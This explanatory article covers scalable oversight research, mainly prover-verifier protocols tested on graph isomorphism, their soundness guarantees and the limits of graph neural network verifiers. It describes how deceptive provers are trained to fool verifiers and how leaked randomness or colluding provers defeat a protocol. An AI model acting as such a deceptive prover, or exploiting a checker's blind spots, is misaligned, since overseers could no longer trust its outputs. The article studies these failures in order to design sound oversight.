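# Testing scalable oversight on small graph problems, and whether the results carry over to language models

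## Background: checking a stronger system, and why researchers start with graphs

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that is more capable at a task than its supervisor, which may be a person or a weaker AI system. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want supervision that works even when a model has knowledge its supervisors lack or is deliberately misleading them. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, describe two possible uses for such supervision. It can be a training method that makes honesty the model's best strategy, or a check that catches false or harmful outputs once the model is in use. Researchers have proposed a number of schemes and have tried some of them first on small artificial tasks. Several of these tasks use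 simple images, such as handwritten digits. Another is to decide whether two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) have the same structure, which a program can determine with certainty when the graphs are small. How much such tests reveal about language models is an open question.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) illustrate the problem with code in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. They imagine a powerful AI system that can solve every one of a set of hard programming tasks, but in a way that nobody can follow well enough to trust. A weaker, trusted system, which could not have written the programs itself, receives a program and a task description in ordinary language, and has to say whether the program does what the description asks. Existing verification software can't do this job because it needs a formal specification, and Hammond and Adam-Day assume that nobody can practically turn the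 description into one. The weak system can read the program but may well miss a subtle bug. It can also ask the strong system questions, such as what a certain loop does when the input is empty, but the answers then come from the system it is checking.

Software companies already face some of this pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large company, reports that AI writes code faster than people can review it, and that developers who used AI for reviewing had no less trouble keeping up. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) on the code-hosting site GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviewing that does take place. Both studies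 concern a shortage of reviewing time. Scalable oversight proper deals with reviewers who have enough time but still cannot tell whether the work is correct.

The problem also arises outside code. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a language model that learns to draft long legal contracts. Whether a passage is right depends on human judgement, and a lawyer would have to read the whole contract to produce one training label.

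### Provers, verifiers and protocols

The vocabulary comes from interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science that dates back to the 1980s. The *prover*, a stronger but untrusted party, tries to convince the *verifier* of a claim. The verifier is weaker but trusted, and it accepts or rejects the claim. Work on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides, calls the verifier the judge. A *protocol* specifies who sends messages to whom, in what order, and who decides. For the code case, one protocol might let the prover send a single message defending the program. Another might let the verifier ask several questions before deciding, and a third might add a second prover who argues that the program is broken. These protocols differ in what can be proved mathematically about them.

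Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, turned the idea into a training set-up in which both parties are neural networks. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly, and the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", correct or not. So both networks gain from a "yes" when the claim is true, but when it is false the prover gains from a "yes" and the verifier from a "no".

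A good protocol is both *complete* and *sound*. It is complete if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a correct claim, and sound if no cheating prover can convince the verifier of an incorrect one, except with small probability. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) defines both properties in much the same way as the older literature. In the code case, completeness means that the verifier accepts working programs when an honest prover defends them, and soundness means that it rejects broken programs no matter who defends them. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything.

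Soundness is the harder of the two to test because it is a claim about every possible prover. A single prover that gets a broken program accepted refutes it. Experiments can't establish it, because they cover only the provers somebody has built, and another might succeed where those failed. A mathematical proof can cover all provers at once.

### Deceptive, incorrect and random provers

A verifier can receive a false claim from a *deceptive* prover, which is trying to get the claim accepted even though it is false, or from an *incorrect* prover, which is mistaken. An incorrect prover might, for example, defend a broken program because it missed the bug.

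Research on honesty in language models makes a similar distinction based on belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats lying as stating something one believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it as true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence, where a system makes a false statement that it assesses as true. It also acknowledges that researchers often have no insight into what a model assesses as true, if it assesses anything, and that honesty then has no operational definition.

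Prover-verifier experiments avoid that difficulty by setting the prover's incentive, so researchers don't have to work out what it believes. Anil and colleagues reward their prover for persuasion regardless of the truth. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) uses a "sneaky" prover, trained to fool the verifier into accepting incorrect solutions. In these experiments, "deceptive" therefore describes what training rewards. That definition does not settle whether a network trained this way behaves like a language model that misleads people for reasons of its own.

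An experimenter who tests a protocol only with honest mistakes will overestimate how safe it is. Suppose a verifier catches 99 out of 100 kinds of bug. If an incorrect prover's mistakes are spread evenly over the 100 kinds, the verifier lets through one broken program in a hundred. But a deceptive prover that has found the kind the verifier misses can use it every time, and the verifier will then let through every broken program.

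A *random* prover picks its messages at random, so it neither deceives nor makes mistakes in any interesting sense. Hammond and Adam-Day use one as a baseline. The verifier still exchanges messages with the prover, but they contain no information about the answer, so any accuracy comes from the verifier alone. Researchers can also remove the prover and let the verifier decide by itself. Without a baseline like these, a high score might only mean that the verifier never needed help.

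### Why the tasks that matter make poor tests

To measure soundness, an experimenter has to give the verifier claims that the experimenter knows are false and count how many it accepts. On tasks that call for scalable oversight, nobody reliably knows which claims are false. If a trusted party did, that party could check the claims, and scalable oversight would not be needed.

Bowman and colleagues describe the overseers of future models as people who have many tools, including a capable but untrustworthy AI system, but no straightforward way to be certain that any particular decision is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) similarly requires the protocol to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. But an experimenter studying such a case is in the same position as the overseer, and cannot tell whether the verifier was persuaded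 by a good argument or a clever false one.

Researchers need to know the right answers even before scoring starts. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues simulate truthful and lying agents by instructing a language model to argue for a given answer, which requires knowing which answer is right.

Grades can be unreliable even for real tasks that already have a way to check answers, such as programming problems with automatic tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used test of AI coding ability, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, many of the tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they come from real software projects. If a verifier accepts a program that the tests reject, the prover may have fooled it, or the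 program may be fine and the tests too strict. A careful soundness claim is about an error rate of perhaps a few per cent, which cannot be measured against grades this uncertain.

### Graph isomorphism, a question with certain answers

Hence the appeal of a *toy problem*, a small artificial task whose correct answer is known for every case. Graphs supply one.

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. Only the connections matter, not the names of the nodes or their positions on the page. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if one can rename the nodes of the first so that its edges become exactly the edges of the second.

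On four nodes A, B, C and D, the edges A–B, B–C and C–D form a path, while the edges A–B, A–C and A–D form a star with A at its centre. Both graphs have three edges, but they are not isomorphic. In the star, A has three neighbours. No node of the path has more than two, and renaming a node cannot change how many neighbours it has. The path is isomorphic to the graph with edges B–D, A–D and A–C, although their edge lists look different, because renaming A as B, B as D, C as A and D as C turns the path into that graph.

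A graph with four nodes has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible renamings, few enough to try by hand. A graph with ten nodes has 10! = 3,628,800. For each renaming, a program has to compare at most 45 pairs of nodes (10 × 9 / 2). That is about 163 million simple comparisons in the worst case, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The graphs are isomorphic if any renaming matches and not isomorphic if none does, so the program can determine the answer without relying on anyone's judgement.

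Trying every renaming stops being practical soon after that, since twenty nodes already allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Better algorithms can handle much larger graphs, although nobody has found one that provably runs in polynomial time on every pair (that is, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of nodes). This hardly matters for an experiment on small graphs. Hammond and Adam-Day use graphs of 7 to 11 nodes, and 11 nodes allow just under 40 million renamings. Half the labels need no search at all, because one makes an isomorphic pair by taking a graph and shuffling the names of its nodes.

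The task has the same form as the code case. The verifier receives two graphs instead of a description and a program, and the claim is that the graphs are isomorphic. The prover is strong enough to work out the answer, but the verifier is not. The one important difference is that the experimenter can look up afterwards whether the prover fooled the verifier.

### What an experimenter gains, and what stays open

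The main advantage of small graph problems is that their correct answers are known with certainty, but they also provide a practically unlimited supply of test cases. Each of the 45 possible edges among ten named nodes is either present or absent, which gives 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, graphs. Many of these differ only in how the nodes are named, but at most 3,628,800 can share a single structure, so there must be more than nine million different structures on ten nodes alone. An experimenter can train on some of them and test on others. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of generated reasoning tasks for training language models, also relies on a large supply of cases to separate real improvement in reasoning from familiarity with a fixed dataset. One of its difficulty settings is the number of nodes in a graph.

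An experimenter can also adjust how capable the verifier is. A graph neural network takes a graph as input and keeps a list of numbers for each node. Each layer updates a node's list using the lists of its neighbours. After two layers, a node's numbers can reflect only what lies within two steps of it, so a network with few layers cannot detect some differences that a deeper one can. Hammond and Adam-Day combine this limit with a measure of how hard each pair of graphs is to tell apart, based on the Weisfeiler-Leman test (a standard procedure for distinguishing graphs), to put a theoretical ceiling on what the verifier can achieve alone. This suits their definition of a prover-verifier game, which requires a verifier that cannot solve the problem unaided and a prover that can. With language models, an experimenter has to pick a weaker and a stronger model and hope that the gap between them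 is of this kind.

Small networks also take little compute to train. An experimenter can repeat a run from many random starting points, swap one protocol for another while keeping everything else the same, or freeze a trained verifier and train a new prover to fool it. These experiments don't prove soundness, but a verifier that withstands many such attacks has passed a harder test than one tested only against the prover it trained with.

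It is still unclear whether results from graph problems hold for language models. There is some reason to hope so, because a protocol's rules and rewards don't mention graphs. A verifier could also question a prover about a program, and the prover could still earn its reward by persuading the verifier. Researchers in other fields also worry about whether success on toy problems carries over. *Game2Real-Bench* (2026), for example, asks in its subtitle whether toy games "transfer to real-world visual reasoning".

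There are specific reasons to doubt that results on graphs carry over to language models. Graph isomorphism has an exact definition, while in the contract example of Chen and colleagues, human judgement determines what is correct. They note that classical results on interactive proofs assume a computation with a precise mathematical description. A prover in Hammond and Adam-Day's graph task can do little more than point at nodes, whereas a language model can flatter, change the subject or hide a weak step in a long explanation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* also raises the possibility that an exchange could establish the right conclusion but leave the overseer with an interpretation of the evidence that the prover chose for strategic reasons. A graph test that records only "accept" or "reject" would count that exchange as a success.

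Hammond and Adam-Day say their two test domains, graphs and code, are far from representative of what current AI systems do. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that a mechanism that scores well in experiments like theirs may work that well only where the true answer is available. This second concern applies fully to graph isomorphism, which researchers choose because its true answer is always available.

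## What mathematics guarantees about graph proofs

In the 1980s, mathematicians proved that some protocols for graph problems are sound against every possible prover. The verifier's task depends on whether the prover claims that two graphs are isomorphic or that they are not.

A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic with one message, a renaming of the vertices that turns one graph into the other. The verifier applies the renaming and compares the edges. If the graphs are not isomorphic, every renaming fails this check, so a cheating prover can never succeed. The check is quick, even though finding the renaming may take a long search.

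The claim "not isomorphic" is harder to support. Sometimes the prover can point to an obvious difference, as with the path and the star. But many non-isomorphic pairs agree on every simple measure, and no known form of short written proof works for all of them. The prover could list all the renamings and show that each one fails, but checking that list would mean redoing the whole search. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) shows that a prover can still convince the verifier if the verifier can ask questions and toss coins.

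### Asking which graph it was

Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\* = RE*, and Goldbring (2021), in *The Connes Embedding Problem*, both use the protocol to introduce interactive proofs. The two parties start with graphs G₀ and G₁, which the prover claims are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick G₀ or G₁.
2. It shuffles the names of the chosen graph's nodes, with every renaming equally likely, and sends the result, H, to the prover.
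3. The prover answers "G₀" or "G₁".
4. The verifier accepts if the answer matches the coin and rejects otherwise.

Let G₀ be the path A–B, B–C, C–D and G₁ the star A–B, A–C, A–D. Suppose the coin picks the star, and the shuffle turns A into C, B into A, C into D and D into B. The prover receives H, which has the edges C–A, C–D and C–B. Node C has three neighbours, so H must have come from the star. The prover can always tell the two apart, because no shuffle turns a path into a star. With larger graphs, it may have to search through all the renamings to find which graph matches H, but H can match only one of them, so an honest prover never fails.

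If we replace the star with the graph from the earlier example (B–D, A–D, A–C), both graphs are paths and the prover's claim is false. Four named nodes allow exactly twelve different paths. The verifier can shuffle G₀ in 24 ways, and each of the twelve paths results from two of them, since a path read backwards has the same edges. The same is true of G₁. Any H the prover receives therefore had a probability of 1/12 whether the coin picked G₀ or G₁. So H contains no information about the coin, and any answer the prover gives is right with a probability of exactly one half.

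This works for isomorphic graphs of any size. Shuffling G₁ is the same as renaming the vertices of G₀ to get G₁ and then shuffling. Each shuffle of G₁ therefore pairs with exactly one shuffle of G₀ that gives the same H, so the two graphs produce each H equally often. The argument doesn't depend on how the prover thinks or how much computing power it has, so it also applies to provers that nobody has built yet.

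The verifier can reduce the 50% chance of accepting a false claim by repeating the round with a new coin flip and a new shuffle each time, and accepting only if every answer is right. An honest prover still succeeds every time, but a cheating prover's chance of success falls to 1/1,024 (about 0.1%) after ten rounds and 1/1,048,576 (about one in a million) after twenty.

These guarantees depend on the coin staying secret. A prover that can see it will answer correctly whatever the graphs are, so twenty rounds give no more protection than one. A partial leak is also damaging. If a flawed random-number generator lets the prover guess the coin correctly 90% of the time, its chance of passing all twenty rounds is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The verifier can also reveal the coin by shuffling badly. In the example with two paths, a verifier that fails to shuffle sends either A–B, B–C, C–D or B–D, A–D,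 A–C, and the prover can identify the coin flip from the list of edges it receives.

Goldreich and colleagues cite a result by Goldwasser and Sipser that any interactive proof in which the verifier's coin flips are secret can be replaced by one in which they are public, with at most two more messages. For graph non-isomorphism, the public-coin proof is a different protocol from the one above. The verifier still needs randomness, because if its questions follow a fixed rule, the prover can work them all out beforehand and send the entire conversation as a single message. Goldbring explains that interaction without randomness therefore adds essentially nothing to a one-message proof.

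### The formal definition of a valid proof system

Hammond and Adam-Day take their definition from this literature. Let X be the set of possible inputs, here pairs of graphs, and S the subset for which the claim is true. A prover p and a verifier v form an (ε_c, ε_s)-valid proof system for S if ε_c + ε_s < 1 and two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** for every x in S, v accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c after interacting with p.
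- **Soundness:** for every x outside S, v rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s after interacting with any prover p′.

Both conditions apply to every input, including rare ones. One round of the non-isomorphism protocol is (0, 1/2)-valid, and ten rounds are (0, 1/1,024)-valid. The one-message proof of isomorphism is (0, 0)-valid.

The two errors have to sum to less than 1 because a verifier can reach 1 by guessing. If it accepts 30% of all claims at random, it wrongly rejects 70% of the true ones and wrongly accepts 30% of the false ones. A valid system only has to do better than that, so errors of 0.45 and 0.5 would qualify. A single run of such a system is of little use, but the verifier can run it many times and accept if more than, say, 52.5% of the runs succeed, which reduces both errors. Goldreich and colleagues use a much stricter definition, in which both errors must eventually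 fall below 1/nᶜ for every constant c as the input length n grows.

### Five protocols for trained provers and verifiers

In the non-isomorphism protocol, a person wrote the verifier's program. Hammond and Adam-Day want a neural network to learn the verifier's role, so they specify only which players may send messages and how each is rewarded. They compare several such protocols and assign each a complexity class, which is the set of problems the protocol could handle with ideal players. An ideal prover has unlimited computing power, while an ideal verifier can toss coins but must finish in polynomial time.

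| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| adp | One | One message, then the decision | NP |
| mac | One helpful, one unhelpful | One message from either, then the decision | MA |
| debate | Two opponents | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| nip | One | Many rounds | PSPACE |
| mnip | Two partners, kept apart | Many rounds | NEXP |

NP contains the problems whose true claims have short proofs that a verifier can check without randomness. In MA, the verifier may use randomness and occasionally err. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. NEXP contains the problems whose proofs can take exponential time to check. Each class includes the ones before it. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP and that NEXP is larger still, but Goldbring notes that nobody has proved either.

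Anil and colleagues called their original set-up the "abstract decision problem" (*adp*). The prover sends one message, always the same one for a given input, and the verifier decides. An adp prover could prove isomorphism by sending the renaming, if a message may be that long. Nobody knows whether a single message can ever be enough to prove non-isomorphism.

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two provers each announce an answer and argue for it. The verifier picks the prover it judges to be right, and that prover is rewarded. If provers may send a whole renaming of the vertices, debate could settle whether two graphs are isomorphic or not. The prover arguing "isomorphic" must produce a renaming, and if the renaming fails the check, the verifier sides with the opponent.

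*mac* is short for Merlin-Arthur classifier, a 2024 proposal by Wäldchen and colleagues. A coin toss decides whether a helpful or an unhelpful prover sends the verifier one feature of the input. The verifier doesn't know which prover sent it and may answer "not sure". Training rewards only the correct answer when the feature comes from the helpful prover, but also rewards "not sure" when it comes from the unhelpful one, so the verifier can guard against misleading evidence by abstaining.

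Hammond and Adam-Day introduce the other two protocols. In *nip* (neural interactive proof), a single prover and the verifier take turns until the verifier ends the exchange. The non-isomorphism protocol fits this format. *mnip* adds a second prover with the same goal as the first. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions start, so the verifier can check their answers against each other.

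Ji and colleagues use a graph problem to show the benefit of cross-examining two provers. Suppose the provers claim that the nodes of a large graph can be split into two groups so that at least 90% of the edges run between the groups. Assume that if the claim is false, no split achieves more than 60%, and, for simplicity, that every node has the same number of neighbours. The verifier picks a random edge and sends each prover one of its two ends, chosen independently. Each prover names a group for its node. The verifier accepts if the provers received the same node and their answers agree, or if they received different nodes and their answers differ.

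Honest provers always pass when they receive the same node, which happens half the time, and pass at least 90% of the time otherwise, so they pass at least 95% of the time overall. Cheating provers pass at most 90% of the time, and repeating the test can widen the gap. The verifier reads only two bits per round, however large the graph is. But if the provers could compare questions, they could answer "same camp" or "different camps" as needed and pass every time without having a split. The protocol therefore depends on keeping the provers apart, just as the non-isomorphism protocol depends on keeping the coin secret.

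### The nip game and its equilibria

A learning system needs a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Write W₁ for the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim and W₀ for its highest probability of error on any false claim. The losses in the nip game are:

- prover's loss = W₁ − W₀
- verifier's loss = W₁ + W₀

Both parties lose when the verifier rejects true claims, but the prover gains when the verifier wrongly accepts false ones, while the verifier still loses. In one round of the non-isomorphism protocol, the verifier never rejects a true claim (W₁ = 0) and accepts a false one with probability 1/2 (W₀ = 1/2), so the prover's loss is −1/2 and the verifier's is 1/2. If the coin leaks and the prover exploits it, W₀ rises to 1, the prover's loss falls to −1, and the verifier's rises to 1.

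Hammond and Adam-Day connect these losses to the definition of validity in Theorem 8. They prove that, for any problem that has a valid proof system, a prover and a verifier form a valid system if and only if they are an approximate *verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium* of the nip game. In such an equilibrium, the verifier first commits to a strategy, chosen with the prover's best response in mind, and the prover then plays that response.

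The order of moves matters because soundness has to hold against any prover. A prover that moves second can search for weaknesses in the verifier, so a verifier whose loss stays low even then has no serious weakness. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither party can gain by changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. A prover that sends noise and a verifier that ignores it can meet that condition, because using the noise wouldn't help the verifier, and the prover gains nothing by sending useful messages if they will be ignored.

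"Approximate" is a loose requirement here. If the best valid system has a total error of 0.1, the prover's strategy may fall short of its best response by any amount less than 0.9. The gap can be this large because any system with a total error below 1 counts as valid. A pair of networks can therefore satisfy the theorem and still make far too many mistakes for practical use, unless the verifier repeats the exchange.

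Anil and colleagues had proved a similar correspondence for adp, but only where a valid system exists with a deterministic verifier that never accepts a false claim. That restriction keeps adp within NP. In Proposition 7, Hammond and Adam-Day state that without the restriction, a valid system need not be an equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be valid.

Their example has four inputs, 0 to 3, and the claim is that the input is odd. The verifier chooses at random between two rules. With probability 5/8 it accepts the messages 1 and 2, and with probability 3/8 it accepts the messages 0 and 1. The prover sends 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones, so the verifier always accepts odd inputs and accepts even ones with probability 3/8. No strategy available to the prover can raise the acceptance probability for even inputs above 5/8, so the system is valid. But the prover can do better by sending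 2 when the input is 2, which raises the probability that the verifier accepts this false claim from 3/8 to 5/8. The original pair of strategies is therefore valid but not an equilibrium.

The same example is also meant to show an equilibrium that isn't valid, but the printed calculation does not work. In it, the verifier accepts input 1 only some of the time, although the prover sends the message 1 for that input and all the verifier's rules accept that message. The conclusion is still plausible, because the losses in adp are averages over the inputs, and an average can stay low despite a serious failure on a rare input.

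### Worst-case and average loss

Suppose a verifier can follow either of two rules. Rule A is always right except on one true claim and one false claim, where it is wrong 90% of the time. Each of these claims turns up once in a thousand inputs. Rule B is wrong 10% of the time on every input. On average, rule A errs on 0.18% of inputs and rule B on 10%, so ordinary training would favour rule A, and the logarithmic loss in adp favours it too. But rule A isn't valid, because its worst-case error rates on true and false claims sum to 1.8, whereas rule B's sum to 0.2. A deceptive prover that can choose which false claim to defend will choose the one that rule A usually gets wrong.

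Hence nip uses worst-case losses, but nobody can compute the worst case over all inputs from a finite set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day give two conditions (Proposition 9) under which minimising the average loss on a large enough sample is nearly as good as minimising the worst case. First, the worst error in the sample must be close to the worst error anywhere, for every strategy the networks could adopt. Second, the strategy with the best average on the sample must have a worst case on the sample within some margin ρ of the best achievable. If both hold, then with high probability the trained system's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible one by at most ρ plus a small sampling error.

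Rule A shows how the condition on the sample can fail. A sample of 500 inputs has about a 61% chance of missing a given claim that appears once in a thousand inputs, and a worst case that isn't in the sample cannot influence training. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the sample is representative in this sense if, among other things, the error changes only gradually between similar inputs, since nearby examples then indicate where the error is large. Graphs fit this condition poorly because moving a single edge can turn an isomorphic pair into a non-isomorphic one, and a verifier that treats the two pairs alike will be wrong about one of them.

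An alternative is to add a third player, an adversary that looks for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. Proposition 10 shows that this game has the same equilibria for the prover and verifier as the original one. The result assumes the adversary can produce any input with its correct label, which is realistic for small graphs but usually not for tasks that call for scalable oversight.

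### Whether training finds the equilibrium

Theorem 8 identifies the valid pairs of strategies, but two networks that start from random settings still have to learn one. Hammond and Adam-Day discuss a method in which the prover learns much faster than the verifier, so that the verifier always faces something close to a best response. Under suitable conditions, this converges with high probability, but only to the neighbourhood of a *local* equilibrium, where each network's strategy is the best among similar ones. A verifier at a local equilibrium is robust to small changes in its prover, but a very different prover might still fool it, which would violate soundness.

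The method also takes a lot of computation, because each update of the verifier depends on how the prover's best response would shift, and calculating that shift exactly is infeasible for a large prover. An approximation that takes less computation may not converge. Hammond and Adam-Day left out some of these more advanced techniques when they trained networks on graphs, so even the local convergence result doesn't directly apply to their experiment.

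They acknowledge that the complexity theory behind their protocols gives weaker assurances when the players are machine-learning systems, and that nobody should treat the current methods as a guarantee of safety. They call for theorems about learning agents rather than idealised machines, to show how a weak verifier's ability to check a stronger prover depends on the verifier's computing power and the amount of data it has to learn from.

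## How a graph task fixes what the verifier can do alone

On graph tasks, researchers can calculate a limit on the verifier's solo accuracy before they train anything. They can only measure a language model's solo accuracy, which better training or instructions might have raised. The calculation for graphs uses the Weisfeiler-Leman test, which colours the nodes of two graphs in rounds and compares the results. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* (2026) traces the test's simplest form, colour refinement, to a method that Morgan introduced in 1965 for encoding chemical structures.

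### Colouring nodes in rounds

All nodes in both graphs start with the same colour. In each round, every node gets a new colour, and two nodes get the same new colour exactly when their current colours match and they have the same number of neighbours of each colour. If the two graphs have different numbers of nodes of some colour after any round, they are not isomorphic, because renaming nodes cannot change their colours.

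Two trees (connected graphs without loops) each have six nodes, including a centre with three branches. The branches contain one, two and two nodes in the first tree, and one, one and three in the second.

After round one, two nodes share a colour if and only if they have the same degree, or number of neighbours (*Pebble Games and Linear Equations*, 2012). Each tree has one node of degree 3, two of degree 2 and three of degree 1, so round one does not distinguish the trees.

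In round two, each node's colour also reflects the degrees of its neighbours:

| Node's degree | Neighbours' degrees | Nodes in tree 1-2-2 | Nodes in tree 1-1-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Comparing the centres would be enough to show that the trees are not isomorphic, because one centre has two neighbours of degree 2 and the other has only one.

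Grohe and Neuen (2020) state in *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* that the test separates any two non-isomorphic trees, given enough rounds. Their simplest example of a pair it never separates is a hexagon and two separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes, and every node has two neighbours. All twelve nodes still share one colour after round one, so later rounds change nothing. *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) explains such failures by the information available at each node. A node in either graph has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. A walk round a triangle returns to its start after three steps, but the colours don't record that.

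If the test colours two graphs differently, they therefore can't be isomorphic, but if the colours match, they may or may not be. Grohe and Neuen also describe stronger versions that colour pairs or larger groups of nodes. Colouring pairs separates the hexagon from the triangles, but whatever the group size, some non-isomorphic graphs still get matching colours.

### Why a layer can do no more than a round

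The verifier in the graph experiment contains a graph neural network of the common *message-passing* type. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write one layer of such a network in this general form:

new numbers for node v = COMBINE(old numbers for v, AGGREGATE(old numbers of v's neighbours))

This is the same operation as a round of colouring, with lists of numbers in place of colours. Xu and colleagues prove, layer by layer, that the network cannot separate two graphs that the test fails to separate. Suppose that nodes of the same colour start with the same numbers, and that this still holds after some number of rounds and layers. If two nodes share a colour after the next round, they had the same colour before it and their neighbours had the same collection of colours. So they also had the same numbers, and their neighbours had the same collection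 of numbers. The next layer applies the same functions to both nodes, so they get the same numbers again.

If two graphs have the same colour counts after k rounds, a k-layer network therefore ends up with the same collection of numbers for both. The network's final step turns that collection into a single output and ignores the order of the nodes, so both graphs get the same output. A one-layer network cannot tell the two trees apart, however wide it is and however long it trains, but a two-layer network can. No number of layers will let a network tell the hexagon from the triangles.

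A badly designed network can fall far short of this upper bound. If AGGREGATE takes an average, a node with three identical neighbours gets the same result as a node with one, so a network whose nodes all start alike cannot compute even their degrees. Xu and colleagues found that networks of this kind did no better than guessing on graphs from Reddit in which every node had the same starting number. Their design, the Graph Isomorphism Network, adds up the neighbours' numbers instead, and they prove that with suitable functions and enough layers it separates every pair of graphs that the test separates. Hammond and Adam-Day use this design with two layers for the verifier and five for the prover.

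### The graph pairs and the 65% ceiling

A two-layer verifier is weak only if the dataset contains enough pairs that need more than two rounds, and random graphs rarely form such pairs. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs* notes that the probability of colour refinement separating two random non-isomorphic graphs approaches 1 as the graphs grow. Most random pairs of small graphs are also easy to separate. If each possible edge among ten nodes is present with probability one half, two independent graphs have the same number of edges only about 8% of the time. Otherwise their degrees differ, and the first round separates them. On a dataset split evenly between isomorphic pairs and such random pairs, even a one-layer verifier could score about 96%, which would leave the prover almost nothing to add.

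Hammond and Adam-Day therefore control how many pairs of each difficulty go into the dataset. They generate graphs with the Erdős-Rényi model, which includes each possible edge independently with a fixed probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Half of their 10,000 pairs are non-isomorphic. Of these, 10% need one round of the test, 20% need two, and the rest need more. They make half of the isomorphic pairs by shuffling graphs from the non-isomorphic pairs, and the other half by shuffling newly generated graphs.

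| Kind of pair | Number | Do two rounds show a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-isomorphic, one round needed | 500 | Yes |
| Non-isomorphic, two rounds needed | 1,000 | Yes |
| Non-isomorphic, more than two needed | 3,500 | No |
| Isomorphic, reused graph | 2,500 | No |
| Isomorphic, new graph | 2,500 | No |

Hammond and Adam-Day give no number for the resulting ceiling, but the recipe allows one to work it out. The verifier can recognise 1,500 pairs as non-isomorphic. The other 8,500 show no difference after two rounds, and its best policy is to call them all isomorphic, which is right for 5,000 of them. Its accuracy is then

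0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.65, or 65%.

For a one-layer verifier, the same arithmetic gives a ceiling of 55%. The recipe gives no breakdown beyond two rounds, so the ceiling for three or more layers is unknown. The test set contains a fifth of the pairs, and a random split could change its mix enough to shift the ceiling by about one percentage point.

At 65% accuracy, the verifier accepts every true claim that two graphs are isomorphic, but also 70% of the false ones. Its worst-case error on false claims is 100%, because it accepts each of the 3,500 hard pairs every time. So it isn't sound by itself, and repeating its check would not help.

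The verifier also has a transformer layer in which the nodes of each graph receive numbers from the nodes of the other. This layer doesn't help the verifier tell more graphs apart on its own, because its only input is the numbers produced by the first two layers, with no further information about edges. For a hard pair, that input is the same as it would be for one of the two graphs and a shuffled copy of it.

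### How firm the figure is

The 65% ceiling for a two-layer verifier depends on how rounds are counted. Hammond and Adam-Day define a pair's score as the number of rounds needed to determine that its graphs are not isomorphic, but they don't give the starting colours. Their categories are one, two and more than two rounds, and the lack of a category for zero fits a uniform start. If the colouring started from degrees instead, a score of two would correspond to three rounds from a uniform start, and the ceiling would fall to 55%. The ceiling would rise if the network received each node's degree at the outset, because the network would then be a round ahead. The ceiling also depends on which pairs the categories' shares refer to. The recipe applies them to the non-isomorphic pairs, but if they were shares of the whole dataset, the ceiling would be 80%.

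A more serious complication is that the verifier might learn which graphs tend to appear in non-isomorphic pairs. Graphs from the hard pairs may be unusual, for example in having many nodes of the same degree. Suppose the verifier could recognise all of them, no newly generated graph resembled them, and it answered "not isomorphic" whenever it saw one. It would be right about all 3,500 hard pairs but wrong about the roughly 1,750 isomorphic pairs made from the same graphs (70% of the 2,500 reused ones). It would get everything else right, for an accuracy of 82.5%.

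That is an extreme case, and a trained network may not come close to it, but it means that 65% is a strict ceiling only for a verifier that judges a pair by comparing its two graphs. Hammond and Adam-Day could have removed this exception by making all the isomorphic pairs from reused graphs. Hard graphs would then appear equally often in both kinds of pair, so recognising them would not help, and the ceiling would be 65% for any two-layer verifier whose nodes start alike.

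### What a gain above the ceiling means

An accuracy of 90% would exceed even the looser limit, so the verifier could not have reached it without the interaction. With a language model as verifier, the same score could reflect an ability that the model already had but did not show in the solo test.

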